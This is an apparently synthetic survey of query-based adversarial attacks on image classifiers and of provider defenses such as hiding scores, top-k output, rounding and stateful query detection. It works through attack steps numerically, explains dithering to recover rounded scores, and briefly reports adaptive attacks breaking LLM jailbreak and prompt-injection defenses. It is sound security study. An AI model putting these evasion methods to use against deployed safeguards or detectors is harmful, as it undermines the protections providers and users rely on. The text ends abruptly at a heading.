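# Defenses against query-based attacks on machine-learning models, and how they were broken

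## Query attacks and what a model's provider can change

A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into classes: photographs by what they show, emails into spam and ordinary mail, programs into malware and harmless software. It computes a score for every class and picks the highest. Many companies sell access to classifiers that they keep on their own servers. A customer sends an input, called a query, and gets an answer without receiving the model itself.

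Hiding a model doesn't keep it safe from query-based attacks, in which an attacker sends many slightly different inputs, compares the answers, and works out from the differences how to alter an input so that the model gets it wrong. The company that runs the service, its provider, controls everything that passes between the model and the customer, so it can return less information, blur its answers, keep a record of past queries, charge for each query, or limit their number. Researchers have proposed defenses of all these kinds, and other researchers have broken many of them.

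### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. To a computer, an image is a list of brightness values between 0 and 1, one per pixel if the image is grey and three if it is in colour. An attacker can change these values so slightly that a picture of a dog looks the same to a person, but the classifier gives another class the highest score.

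"Slightly" needs a definition, since otherwise the attacker could swap the dog for a picture of a cat and claim success. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, usually written ε, which is the largest change to the original input that a successful attack may make. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition. Let x be an image that the model correctly puts in class y. A second image x′ is an adversarial example for x if the model's highest score on x′ goes to a class other than y, the distance between x′ and x is at most ε, and every number in x′ lies between 0 and 1. An untargeted attack can succeed with any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to reach one class that the attacker chose beforehand, which is harder.

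The field mostly uses two measures of distance. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number. The l2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose an attacker changes each pixel of a four-pixel grey image by 0.05, from (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90) to (0.25, 0.45, 0.75, 0.85). The l-infinity distance is 0.05 and the l2 distance is √(4 × 0.05²) = 0.10. If the attacker instead changes only the first pixel, from 0.20 to 0.30, the l2 distance is still 0.10 but the l-infinity distance doubles to 0.10. An l-infinity budget therefore allows small changes to every pixel, while an l2 budget leaves room for large changes to a few.

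The gap between l2 and l-infinity distance grows with the size of the image. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, calculate that adding 0.05 to every number in a 32-by-32-pixel colour image gives an l2 distance of 2.77. An l-infinity budget of 0.05, about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, is common in work on query-based attacks.

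These budgets are partly a convenience. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the budgets match real threats poorly, since a malware author doesn't care how much of a program changes as long as it still does its damage. They still defend the budgets because they are exact enough to test, and a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too.

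### What the attacker gets to see

An attacker with full access to a model has its parameters and can compute its gradient, which gives, for each number in the input, how fast a chosen score rises as that number increases. The standard way to make an adversarial example is to change the input in repeated small steps that follow the gradient. Someone attacking a remote service doesn't have the parameters needed to compute the gradient, and how well their attack works depends on what the service returns.

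With score access, the attacker sees the model's probabilities or confidence scores for all classes. With top-k access, the attacker sees only the k highest-ranked classes, with or without their scores, and with hard-label access, only the predicted class. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gave a commercial example of each. Clarifai's filter for "not safe for work" images returned a probability. Google Cloud Vision returned confidence scores for some of the top classes, and the number of classes varied by image. Google Photos labeled users' pictures without giving scores. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates attackers who have the whole model from those who see its output scores and those who see only the text it generates.

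A transfer attack needs few queries or none. The attacker prepares an adversarial example on a substitute model, to which they have full access, and sends it to the target. This works because an example that fools one model often fools another built for the same task, even when their designs and training data differ. Some attackers use an existing model as the substitute, while others query the target to label a set of images and train a substitute on those labels.

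Transfer attacks are unreliable, especially when they are targeted. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Clarifai in which only 18% of the targeted examples transferred, while their own query-based attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The comparison is rough because they attacked a different model. But a transfer attack leaves almost no trace. Chen and colleagues, whose defense looks for suspicious sequences of queries, say it can't catch an attacker who makes none. They propose combining it with a separate defense, in which the provider trains the model on adversarial examples made with other models.

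### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker with score access can't compute the gradient but can estimate it. The obvious method is to change one number in the image slightly, query the model, and see how the score changes. Inception v3, the image classifier that Ilyas and colleagues attacked, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels. At two queries per number, estimating a single gradient requires 2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406 queries, and an attack needs many gradients.

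Their alternative borrows an older optimization method, natural evolution strategies, or NES, and changes all the numbers at once, at random. In a targeted attack it goes like this:

1. Draw random noise u, one number from a normal distribution for each number in the image.
2. Query the model twice, with x + σu and with x − σu, where σ is small, and write down the target class's score each time.
3. Subtract the second score from the first and multiply u by the result. Noise that raised the score a lot then counts for a lot, and noise that lowered it counts in reverse.
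4. Do this for n different draws of noise and average. The result, ĝ, is an estimate of the gradient.
5. Move every number in the image by a fixed step η, up or down according to the sign of ĝ, pull back anything that has left the budget, and start again from the new image.

With P for the target class's score, the estimate and the step are

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

x ← clip(x + η · sign(ĝ))

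where clip keeps the image within ε of the original.

Two pixels are enough to see it work. Let both stand at 0.50, and let the model return 0.60 for "cat" and 0.40 for "dog". The attacker wants "dog" and has an l-infinity budget of 0.10. The attacker doesn't know it, but the dog score rises by 0.8 per unit of brightness in the first pixel and falls by 0.4 per unit in the second. Set σ to 0.01 and take two draws of noise:

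| Noise u | Dog score at x + σu | Dog score at x − σu | Difference | Difference × u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.406 | 0.394 | 0.012 | (0.012, 0.006) |
| (−0.5, 1) | 0.392 | 0.408 | −0.016 | (0.008, −0.016) |

The last column adds up to (0.020, −0.010). Dividing by 2 × 2 × 0.01 gives an estimated gradient of (0.50, −0.25), which is smaller than the true gradient of (0.8, −0.4) but points in the same direction. The step uses only the signs, so the first pixel goes up and the second goes down. With η at 0.03, the image becomes (0.53, 0.47) and the dog score rises to 0.436. Two more rounds with the same signs bring the image to (0.59, 0.41) and the dog score to 0.508, and the model now answers "dog". The three rounds took four queries each, and checking the result took one more, for a total of 13. Each pixel has moved by 0.09.

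The two draws here were chosen to give a neat result. In a real image, with hundreds of thousands of numbers, a few dozen random draws give a very rough estimate, so the attack takes many steps to compensate. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per estimate and a σ of 0.001. Their attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 photographs, each with a random target class and an l-infinity budget of 0.05. The median attack took 11,550 queries, or 231 gradient estimates.

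This method depends on small differences between nearly equal scores, such as 0.406 and 0.394 in the example. The provider can remove this difference by rounding both scores to one decimal place, or hide it by adding random noise much larger than 0.012. Several defenses start from this observation.

### Searching without a gradient

Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues published a year after NES, also needs scores, but it uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. The l-infinity version begins by dividing the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide and randomly shifting each colour channel in each stripe by +ε or −ε. It then picks a square at a random position, gives each colour channel inside it a new random shift, and queries the model. It keeps the change if the true class's lead over the next-highest-scoring class has shrunk, and otherwise discards it. The squares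 start at 5% of the image's area and get smaller on a fixed schedule. The search stops at the first misclassification. On three standard classifiers, with the same ε of 0.05, untargeted attacks took 197, 73 and 31 queries on average, and at most 0.3% of them failed. The median on the third model was one query, which means the initial stripes were enough for at least half of the images.

### Many queries, and similar ones

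The counts below are all for attacks with an l-infinity budget of 0.05 on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first row is from Andriushchenko and colleagues, and the other rows are from Ilyas and colleagues, who adapted NES to each level of access.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Goal | Queries per adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | all scores | any wrong class | 31 to 197 (averages) |
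| NES | all scores | chosen class | 11,550 (median) |
| NES, adapted | top class and its score | chosen class | 49,624 (median) |
| NES, adapted | top class only | chosen class | 2.7 million (median) |

These figures are from 2018 and 2019, and the last one was soon out of date. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) tested five attacks, including hard-label ones, and found that they typically took thousands or tens of thousands of queries. It also states that even the most efficient attacks issue thousands. That fairly describes targeted attacks, but it doesn't fit Square Attack's numbers. An attacker who will accept any wrong class on an undefended model may need only a few dozen queries, which gives a provider much less to notice.

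The queries resemble each other for two reasons. The finished adversarial example has to lie within ε of the original, so an attack that starts at the original stays close to it. The attacker also learns about the model around a given image by sampling points close to that image, as NES does with x + σu and x − σu. Some attacks, mostly those for top-k and hard-label access, start from an image of the target class and move towards the original. Their first and last queries look very different, but each small step still produces a query close to the one before it. Li and colleagues conclude that any attacker of this kind has to submit at least two images that differ only a little, something ordinary customers rarely do.

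### What a provider can change

The most direct change a provider can make is to what the model returns. In the table, the NES attack needed about 230 times as many queries when the model returned only the top class, without any scores. Withholding scores also affects honest customers, who may have wanted to know whether the model was 51% or 99% sure.

A provider can also make its answers partly random. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, study a service that adds a little noise to every input before classifying it. When the attacker compares two scores, the difference comes partly from the attacker's own noise and partly from the provider's. The provider usually can't tell a malicious query from a normal one, so it has to add noise to all of them, and too much noise reduces accuracy. The attacker can respond by sending the same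 image repeatedly and averaging the answers.

Defenses had long treated each input separately, but Chen and colleagues pointed out that a provider sees the whole stream of queries and can store them. A stateful detector compares each new query with the stored ones and reports a collision when two are too similar. The attacker can respond by spreading the queries over several accounts or mixing them with harmless ones. Both tactics are now part of the standard problem, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) assumes an attacker who may use either.

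Queries also take money and time. In 2018 Clarifai gave customers 2,500 free predictions and then charged at least $2.40 per thousand. At that rate the median NES attack with full scores would cost about $22, and the hard-label version, with its 2.7 million queries, would cost about $6,500. Whether $22 deters anyone depends on what a misclassified image is worth to them. A provider can raise the price, cap the number of queries per day, or make new accounts harder to get, for example by requiring a credit card or a phone number.

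Last, the provider decides what to keep secret, within limits. Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows how a system works and lacks only the key, a rule Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning and argue that, even when the model is hidden, a defense shouldn't rely on its algorithm staying secret. Small secrets are acceptable if the provider can easily replace them after a leak and an attacker can't extract them through queries. Fresh random noise for each query meets these conditions, provided that the defense still works when the attacker knows the noise's distribution. Adding the same random vector to every answer doesn't, because an attacker who knows roughly what the model should have returned can subtract that from the answer and recover the vector.

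### Why a defense has to face an adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defense. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) insist that the defender specify the defense completely before the attacker, who knows how it works, designs the attack. If the defender changes anything afterwards, the attacker can design a new attack in response.

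The rule exists because a defense can disrupt one search method without removing any adversarial examples. The best-known case is gradient masking, where something about the model makes its gradient useless for guiding an attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits with this problem. A standard gradient attack, with full access and 100 restarts, left it with 59.8% accuracy at an l2 budget of 2.0. Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores, reduced accuracy to 16.7% by finding adversarial examples that the gradient attack had missed.

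Random testing can't show that a defense is secure either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for one deliberately. Calling a defense secure means that no attack within the rules will work, and the only evidence for this is that capable people tried hard to find one and couldn't.

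Researchers partly followed this advice. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no designers of new defenses tried adaptive attacks on them in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then picked thirteen defenses from leading conferences and got past all of them. The designers had claimed that these defenses could withstand attackers with full access, and most had run adaptive tests. They had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without considering what the new defense required. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, so each defense needs an attack designed for it.

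Defenses against query-based attacks have also been broken by attacks designed to get around them. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues redesigned six existing attacks to evade stateful detectors. Against the best of four detectors, this raised the attack success rate from almost 0% to almost 100%. The rate is the share of attempts that end in an adversarial example within the perturbation and query budgets. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defenses for language models against jailbreaks, where a user gets a model to do what its makers forbid, and prompt injections, where hidden instructions in a document or web page take over the model's task. Earlier evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve, but adaptive attacks raised the rates above 90% for most of them. Two of the defenses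 let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of known attacks but more than 95% of attacks from an adaptive search.

Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack stay within the limits the defense set for itself, so an attack doesn't count if it uses a larger perturbation than the defense claimed to withstand. Testers should also combine the results of different attacks. If one attack fools the model on 50 of 100 images and a second fools it on the other 50, the model is safe on none of them, though either attack alone would suggest that it is safe on half. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend scoring each image by the best attack found for it.

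Nasr and colleagues give their attackers ample computing power because they want to know whether a defense works at all, not how expensive it is to beat. But a provider that sells access by the query may only need to make attacks expensive. Chen and colleagues measure their detector by how many accounts an attacker uses up before succeeding, and don't require it to stop every attack. On that view, a defense has some value if it forces even an adaptive attacker to spend ten million queries on one image, which would cost about $24,000 at Clarifai's old price.

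## Returning only the predicted label

NES depends on small differences between scores, such as 0.406 and 0.394 for "dog" in the two-pixel example. If the provider returns only the predicted label, it returns "cat" for both noisy copies and for almost every other image near the original. The defender reasons that without scores, the attacker has no slope to follow. Earlier work supported this for a while, since Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, knew of no previous attack that worked well from labels alone on deep networks and natural photographs.

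But the label still changes at the model's decision boundary, which is the set of images where the model switches from one class to another. Close to the boundary, a tiny change to an image can flip the label. An attacker can measure the distance to the boundary in a given direction by sending images further and further in that direction until the label changes. This distance generally rises or falls gradually as the direction changes, so it has a slope, which a provider can't hide if it returns correct labels.

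### Walking along the boundary

Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, even if it looks nothing like the original. For an untargeted attack, the attacker draws random pixels until the model gives a wrong answer. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses a real photograph of the target class.

The possible images can be pictured as a map, with the original inside a territory marked "cat" and the starting image far away in "dog". At each step, the attack moves sideways in a random direction, staying the same distance from the original, and then moves slightly towards it. If the model still labels the new image "dog", the attack keeps it. Otherwise, the attack goes back and tries another direction. It soon reaches the border with "cat" and then follows it towards the point nearest the original.

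The attack adjusts its step length according to how often its steps succeed. A smooth boundary looks straight up close, so a short, random sideways step from it stays on the "dog" side about half the time. If far fewer steps do, they are too long, and the attack shortens them.

The final perturbations were about as small as those from the best attacks with full access to the model. Brendel and colleagues needed about 1.2 million queries per image to run the untargeted attack on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, until it stopped improving. An attacker can stop much earlier. In one targeted run, after about 10,000 queries, the image looked to people like a tiger cat, with no trace of the dalmatian the attack had started from, but the model still classified it as a dalmatian. The attack also fooled two Clarifai services, which identify brands and celebrities, using only the names they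 returned. Most of those perturbations were larger, and some left slightly visible noise.

### Estimating a slope from labels

The Boundary Attack throws away every step that fails, although a failed step says as much about where the boundary runs as a successful one. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both. Each round of their attack has three parts:

1. Search between the current adversarial image and the original, halving the gap each time, until the image sits just on the wrong side of the boundary.
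2. Send B copies of this image x, each with a small random perturbation. Add up the perturbations that keep the wrong label and subtract those that lose it.
3. Step in the resulting direction, deeper into the wrong class. If the step loses the wrong label, halve it and try again.

The estimate in the second part is

ĝ = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

where each u_b is a random direction of length 1, δ is small, and φ is +1 for the wrong label and −1 otherwise. On the map, the attacker stands at a wall that runs at a slant, steps straight back from it, and then walks towards the original again. This time they hit the wall at a closer point.

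The two-pixel model shows this with numbers. The original is (0.50, 0.50), the budget is 0.10, and the service now returns only "cat" or "dog". The attacker has an image that the model calls a dog, (0.82, 0.50). It differs from the original only in the first pixel, so the search runs along a single line:

| Query | First pixel | Answer | The boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | dog | 0.50 and 0.66 |
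| 2 | 0.58 | cat | 0.58 and 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.62 | cat | 0.62 and 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.64 | dog | 0.62 and 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.63 | dog | 0.62 and 0.63 |

Five more queries would narrow the gap to about 0.0003. But even at the boundary the first pixel has moved by 0.13, which is over budget, so the attacker needs a better direction. From (0.63, 0.50), they try perturbations of length 0.05 in the directions (0.8, 0.6), (−0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), and the model returns dog, cat and dog. Adding the first and third directions and subtracting the second gives (2.0, −1.0), which points the same way as the true gradient of (0.8, −0.4).

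The l-infinity version of the attack steps in the direction given by the signs, and its first step is as long as the current distance, 0.13. The step reaches (0.76, 0.37), which the model still labels dog. A second search then limits how far each pixel can be from the original. It tries limits of 0.13, 0.065 and 0.0975, and the model returns dog, cat and dog. The last of these images is within budget, and the attack has used 12 queries in total. NES used 13, with access to the full scores.

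Two pixels flatter the attack, and once again the directions were chosen to give a neat result. In a real image, a handful of yes-or-no answers says very little about the gradient, and HopSkipJump sends 100 perturbed copies in its first round and more in later ones. But scores would help less here than one might expect. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, study attacks that follow the slope of the boundary distance. One query is enough to learn whether a small change of direction brings the boundary closer. If the attacker tests q random directions, all at right angles to each other, in an image of d numbers, then the expected squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is

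(1/d) · (1 + (2/π)(q − 1))

A cosine of 1 would be a perfect estimate. If the attacker also knew how steep each slope was, the expression would be q/d. With only the signs, the attacker therefore needs about π/2, or roughly 1.6, times as many directions for the same accuracy. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and 200 directions, the cosine is about 0.029 with signs and 0.036 with exact slopes. Both estimates are poor, and the attack works by making many of them, which takes most of HopSkipJump's queries.

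### Rebuilding the score

Ilyas and colleagues took a more literal route and rebuilt the missing score. Their label-only version of NES makes m copies of an image, each with a little random noise, and counts how many receive the target label:

Ŝ(x) = (number of noisy copies labelled as the target) / m

The share of copies labelled "dog" is 0 deep inside the "cat" region, rises gradually near the boundary, and reaches 1 deep inside the "dog" region. If 20 of 50 copies are labelled "dog" for one image and 23 of 50 for a slightly different one, the shares are 0.40 and 0.46, and NES can use the difference as if it came from real scores. The attack has to stay where the share varies, so it starts from an image of the target class and works towards the original.

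Each gradient estimate uses 50 points, and querying 50 copies of each point raises the number of queries per estimate from 50 to 2,500. This explains much of the attack's median of 2.7 million queries. The attack succeeded on 90% of the 100 images tested.

### How the counts fell

HopSkipJump made hard-label attacks much cheaper. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright ran it and the Boundary Attack on the same 100 ImageNet photographs and the same ResNet-50, and recorded the median l-infinity distance between the adversarial image and the original:

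| Goal | Attack | After 1,000 queries | After 5,000 | After 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any wrong class | Boundary Attack | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
| any wrong class | HopSkipJump | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| chosen class | Boundary Attack | 0.615 | 0.596 | 0.326 |
| chosen class | HopSkipJump | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

With the usual budget of 0.05, an untargeted HopSkipJump attack would succeed on half the images soon after 1,000 queries. The comparison is a little unfair to the Boundary Attack, which minimizes l2 distance. But HopSkipJump also does better on l2. Its untargeted median distance after 5,000 queries (2.30) is lower than the Boundary Attack's after 20,000 (2.71).

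Later attacks used fewer queries by no longer estimating gradients. Under an l-infinity limit, strong perturbations often move every number in the input by the full amount allowed, up or down, so an attacker can search over combinations of plus and minus signs. RayS (2020) starts with all pluses and flips large blocks of signs, then smaller ones, keeping each flip that brings the decision boundary closer. It needs a binary search to measure each improvement. ADBA (2024) avoids most of those queries by testing two candidate directions at the same distance and comparing them more closely only if both change the label.

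Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, improve the starting direction. Their DPAttack splits the original image into small blocks and measures how much each frequency, from coarse shading to fine texture, varies between blocks. It then generates noise with the same mix of frequencies and keeps only the signs. This takes no queries because the attacker already has the image. On ResNet-50, the median distance to the boundary in the starting direction was 0.069, compared with 0.339 for ADBA and 0.533 for RayS, so DPAttack begins close to the budget of 0.05. It then flips whole runs of equal signs in the starting pattern, where RayS and ADBA would cut across them. This reduces the search from about 150,000 separate signs to between 6,000 and 20,000 runs.

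These are its results for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with an l-infinity budget of 0.05:

| Attack | Success within 50 queries | Within 100 | Within 1,000 | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 89.5% | 263 |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 93.5% | 102 |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 97.5% | 39 |

The medians are from runs with a limit of 5,000 queries, in which all three attacks succeeded on every image, so they are comparable, which medians over successful attacks often aren't. Liu and colleagues also tested HopSkipJump and found a success rate of only 21% within 5,000 queries. This is hard to reconcile with the median distance of 0.017 in the earlier table, so their figures are a poor guide to how much attacks have improved since HopSkipJump. Going by HopSkipJump's own results, the number of queries a typical untargeted attack needs fell from a little over 1,000 to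 about 40.

Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services, again with untargeted attacks and a budget of 0.05. DPAttack succeeded on all the images tested at Google and Imagga, 90% at Baidu and 75% at Tencent, with medians of 21 to 23 queries. ADBA succeeded on between 33% and 83%. At these rates, the 2,500 free predictions that Clarifai once gave new customers would cover about a hundred attacks. But these successes may not mean much, because an untargeted attack can count as a success even if it only swaps two labels with similar meanings. In Ilyas and colleagues' tests, for example, Google's labels for one image included both "dog" at 91% and "dog like mammal" at 87%.

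Targeted attacks are still much harder. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, measured how often a sign direction reaches the chosen class at any distance, even far outside the budget. On ImageNet, directions taken from random images of other classes reached it 0.5% of the time, and directions taken from an image of the target class 10% of the time. An attacker can therefore use many queries before finding a direction to refine. GuidedRay tries many varied directions based on target-class images, with one query each. It beat five earlier attacks at every query limit tested, from 500 to 5,000. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their starting noise may do little to steer an image towards a particular class.

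### What hiding scores buys

Returning only the predicted label gives little protection against untargeted attacks. Square Attack, which uses all the scores, took 31 to 197 queries on average, depending on the classifier. DPAttack took 180 with labels alone, at the same l-infinity budget of 0.05. Hiding the scores therefore multiplies the number of queries by at most about six, and the factor may be close to one. This probably understates the value of scores, because Square Attack is seven years older and an attacker with scores could also use DPAttack's starting noise. Still, 180 queries would have cost 43 cents at Clarifai's old price. Changing the model seems to help more. On an ImageNet classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, DPAttack succeeded on only about half the images within 1,000 queries.

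For targeted attacks, the factor of 230 between the two versions of NES is the only figure from one team attacking one classifier, and it's out of date because Chen, Jordan and Wainwright found HopSkipJump more efficient than the label-only version. But HopSkipJump's median perturbation was still 0.091 after 20,000 queries, while NES with scores had reached 0.05 after 11,550, on a different classifier. In 2019, hiding the scores therefore multiplied the number of queries needed for a targeted attack by at least two or so, and by less than 230. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 have probably lowered that range, but measuring by how much would require comparing them with a score-based attack on the same model.

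## Returning a few scores or rounded scores

A provider can return scores for only the few highest-ranked classes, which is called top-k access, or round every score. Either way, the customer still gets the predicted label, so an attacker can ignore the scores and run a hard-label attack. Neither option can therefore protect a model better than hiding the scores altogether, which already does little against untargeted attacks.

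### Keeping the target class on the list

Top-k access seems to block a targeted NES attack. Suppose an attacker wants a picture of skiers to be classified as "dog", and the service returns only the five highest of its thousand class scores. The attacker needs to track how the "dog" score changes, but "dog" isn't in the top five for a picture of skiers, so the attacker can't see its score.

Ilyas and colleagues got around this by starting from a photograph of a dog and gradually turning it into the skiers, without ever letting "dog" drop off the list. Their partial-information attack works like this:

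1. Take an image of the target class and pull every number in it to within 0.5 of the original image.
2. Use NES to estimate which small changes raise the target class's score. This takes 50 queries.
3. Take a step in that direction, staying within the current distance limit. If the target class drops out of the top k, try a shorter step.
4. If a step works, tighten the distance limit by 0.001 and go back to the second step. If even the shortest step fails, loosen the limit again and tighten it by half as much from then on.
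5. Stop when the limit has reached the perturbation budget and the target class ranks first.

The hardest case is k = 1, where the service returns only the top class and its score. The attacker then has to keep the image classified as "dog" throughout, as in the Boundary Attack, but can use the score to find changes that make the model more confident in "dog". Ilyas and colleagues tested this case on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 0.05. The attack succeeded on 93.6% of them, somewhat fewer than NES with all the scores, and took a median of 49,624 queries, about four times as many. Much of the increase probably comes from the number of steps, since going from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes at least 450 rounds, or about 23,000 queries.

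At Clarifai's old price, hiding all but one of the scores raised the cost of an attack from $22 to $113. Hiding that score too raised the median cost by another factor of 54, although better hard-label attacks have since reduced that factor.

Returning only the top k scores does even less against untargeted attacks. Score-based attacks commonly try to reduce the difference between the highest and second-highest scores, according to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026). Square Attack uses this difference, which can be computed from the top two scores, so it runs exactly as before whenever k is at least 2.

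Ilyas and colleagues also tried the partial-information attack on Google Cloud Vision, which was harder to attack than their own classifier. Google published no list of classes, the service returned at most ten labels, and its confidence scores didn't add up to 1. Google's labels for the original photograph of skiers included "skiing" and "ski" but not "dog". The altered image still looked like the original, but the service put "dog" first, with "snow" and "winter" further down. The attack needed a budget of 0.1, twice that used in the laboratory tests. This one image shows that a commercial service with top-k access can be attacked, but it isn't enough to estimate the success rate.

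### Rounding as a privacy measure

Rounding entered machine-learning security as a way to protect private data. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) studied model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's confidence scores to infer private facts about people. With only a person's name and access to a facial-recognition model, they could recover a recognizable picture of that person's face. They tried rounding the scores as one of two countermeasures, and concluded that providers can avoid such attacks with almost no loss of usefulness.

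A year later, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) tested rounding against model extraction, where the attacker uses a model's answers to build a copy of it. Some of the models were decision trees, which put an input through a series of questions until it reaches an endpoint. The attack told endpoints apart by their exact confidence scores, so rounding could make two endpoints look the same. For most of the trees that sorted inputs into classes, rounding to three or four decimal places badly weakened the attack. For two others, including one that rated the importance of emails, rounding gave no protection until the scores had only two decimal places. Rounding had no effect on trees that predicted a number.

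Rounding did much worse against an attacker who trains a neural network on the answers. *ES Attack* (2020) reports that rounding to two decimals made almost no difference to the stolen copy's accuracy, and its best accuracy rose by 0.55% on average. Rounding to one decimal weakened the attack but didn't stop it. Rounding probably had so little effect because training averages over many answers, some rounded up and some down, so the errors mostly cancel. The attack on decision trees relied on single answers being exact, so it couldn't average out the errors. An attacker can also use a stolen copy as the substitute in a transfer attack.

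*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker may not need the scores at all, which is a more basic problem for defenses that disguise the scores and leave the labels unchanged. Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record was in a model's training data, and earlier attacks did this by looking for unusually high confidence. The paper's attack used HopSkipJump to measure how far each input was from the decision boundary, and treated that distance as a stand-in for confidence. It did at least as well as attacks that used all the scores, and two leading score-disguising defenses had little or no effect on it.

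### Recovering the hidden digits

An attacker who keeps using the scores has to deal with rounding. In the earlier two-pixel model, "dog" scores 0.40 at x = (0.50, 0.50). With σ = 0.001, the value Ilyas and colleagues used, and noise u = (1, −0.5), the probes x + σu and x − σu score 0.401 and 0.399. If the service rounds to the nearest 0.01, it returns 0.40 for both, so the attacker can't tell which probe scored higher.

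A score rounded to two decimal places changes at 0.395, 0.405, 0.415 and so on. A difference of 0.002 shows only if one of these points falls between the two true scores. The points are 0.01 apart, so this happens in about 20% of comparisons, and the other 80% show no difference.

The simplest remedy is a wider probe. With σ at 0.01, the same noise gives scores of 0.41 and 0.39, and rounding changes neither. A true difference of at least one rounding step always shows in the rounded scores. But a real model's scores don't follow a straight line, and Aithal and Li (2021) point out in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* that wider probes make the gradient estimate less accurate. Rounding should affect Square Attack less than NES, because Square Attack changes whole squares by large amounts and doesn't need a gradient.

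The other remedy keeps the probes narrow and moves both of them around at random. In the two-pixel model, the attacker can shift the first pixel of both probes by the same random amount, up to 0.00625 either way, which moves both dog scores by up to 0.005. Five evenly spaced shifts give:

| Shift in score | True scores | Returned scores | Returned difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.0045 | 0.3965 and 0.3945 | 0.40 and 0.39 | 0.01 |
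| −0.0025 | 0.3985 and 0.3965 | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0 |
| −0.0005 | 0.4005 and 0.3985 | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0 |
| +0.0015 | 0.4025 and 0.4005 | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0 |
| +0.0035 | 0.4045 and 0.4025 | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0 |

The average returned difference is 0.01 / 5 = 0.002, which is exactly the true difference, although the service never returned a third decimal.

That isn't a coincidence. Call the rounding step s and the true difference D, with D smaller than s. If the random shift spreads the scores evenly over one whole step, a switching point falls between them with probability D/s, and the returned difference is then s. The average is therefore

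(D/s) · s = D

An attacker can recover the digits that the service removed by measuring how often random shifts change the rounded score. The closer the unrounded score is to a point where the rounded score changes, the more often a shift carries it across. Audio engineers use the same technique, called dithering, to preserve quiet sounds in recordings with few bits.

The random shifts have to be large enough to reach a switching point, where the rounded score changes. If the attacker sends the original two probes a thousand times without shifting them, the service returns 0.40 every time, so the difference between the two scores is always zero and averaging doesn't help. An attacker who doesn't know how quickly the score changes with the input can increase the noise until the returned score starts to alternate between two values.

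Label-only NES estimates the missing score in the same way, by querying noisy copies of the input. If the service returns a ranked list of labels, the attack can average the target class's rank across the copies instead of counting how often that class is returned.

Neither remedy helps much at the start of an ordinary targeted attack, when the target's score is close to zero. Aithal and Li measured an average score of 0.0003 for the classes that Inception v3 didn't rank first. A service that rounds to two decimals returns 0.00 for such a class, and a small shift won't change that. Rounding therefore hides low-ranked classes much as top-k access does, and the attacker can respond the same way, by starting from an image of the target class.

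### Rounding compared with noise

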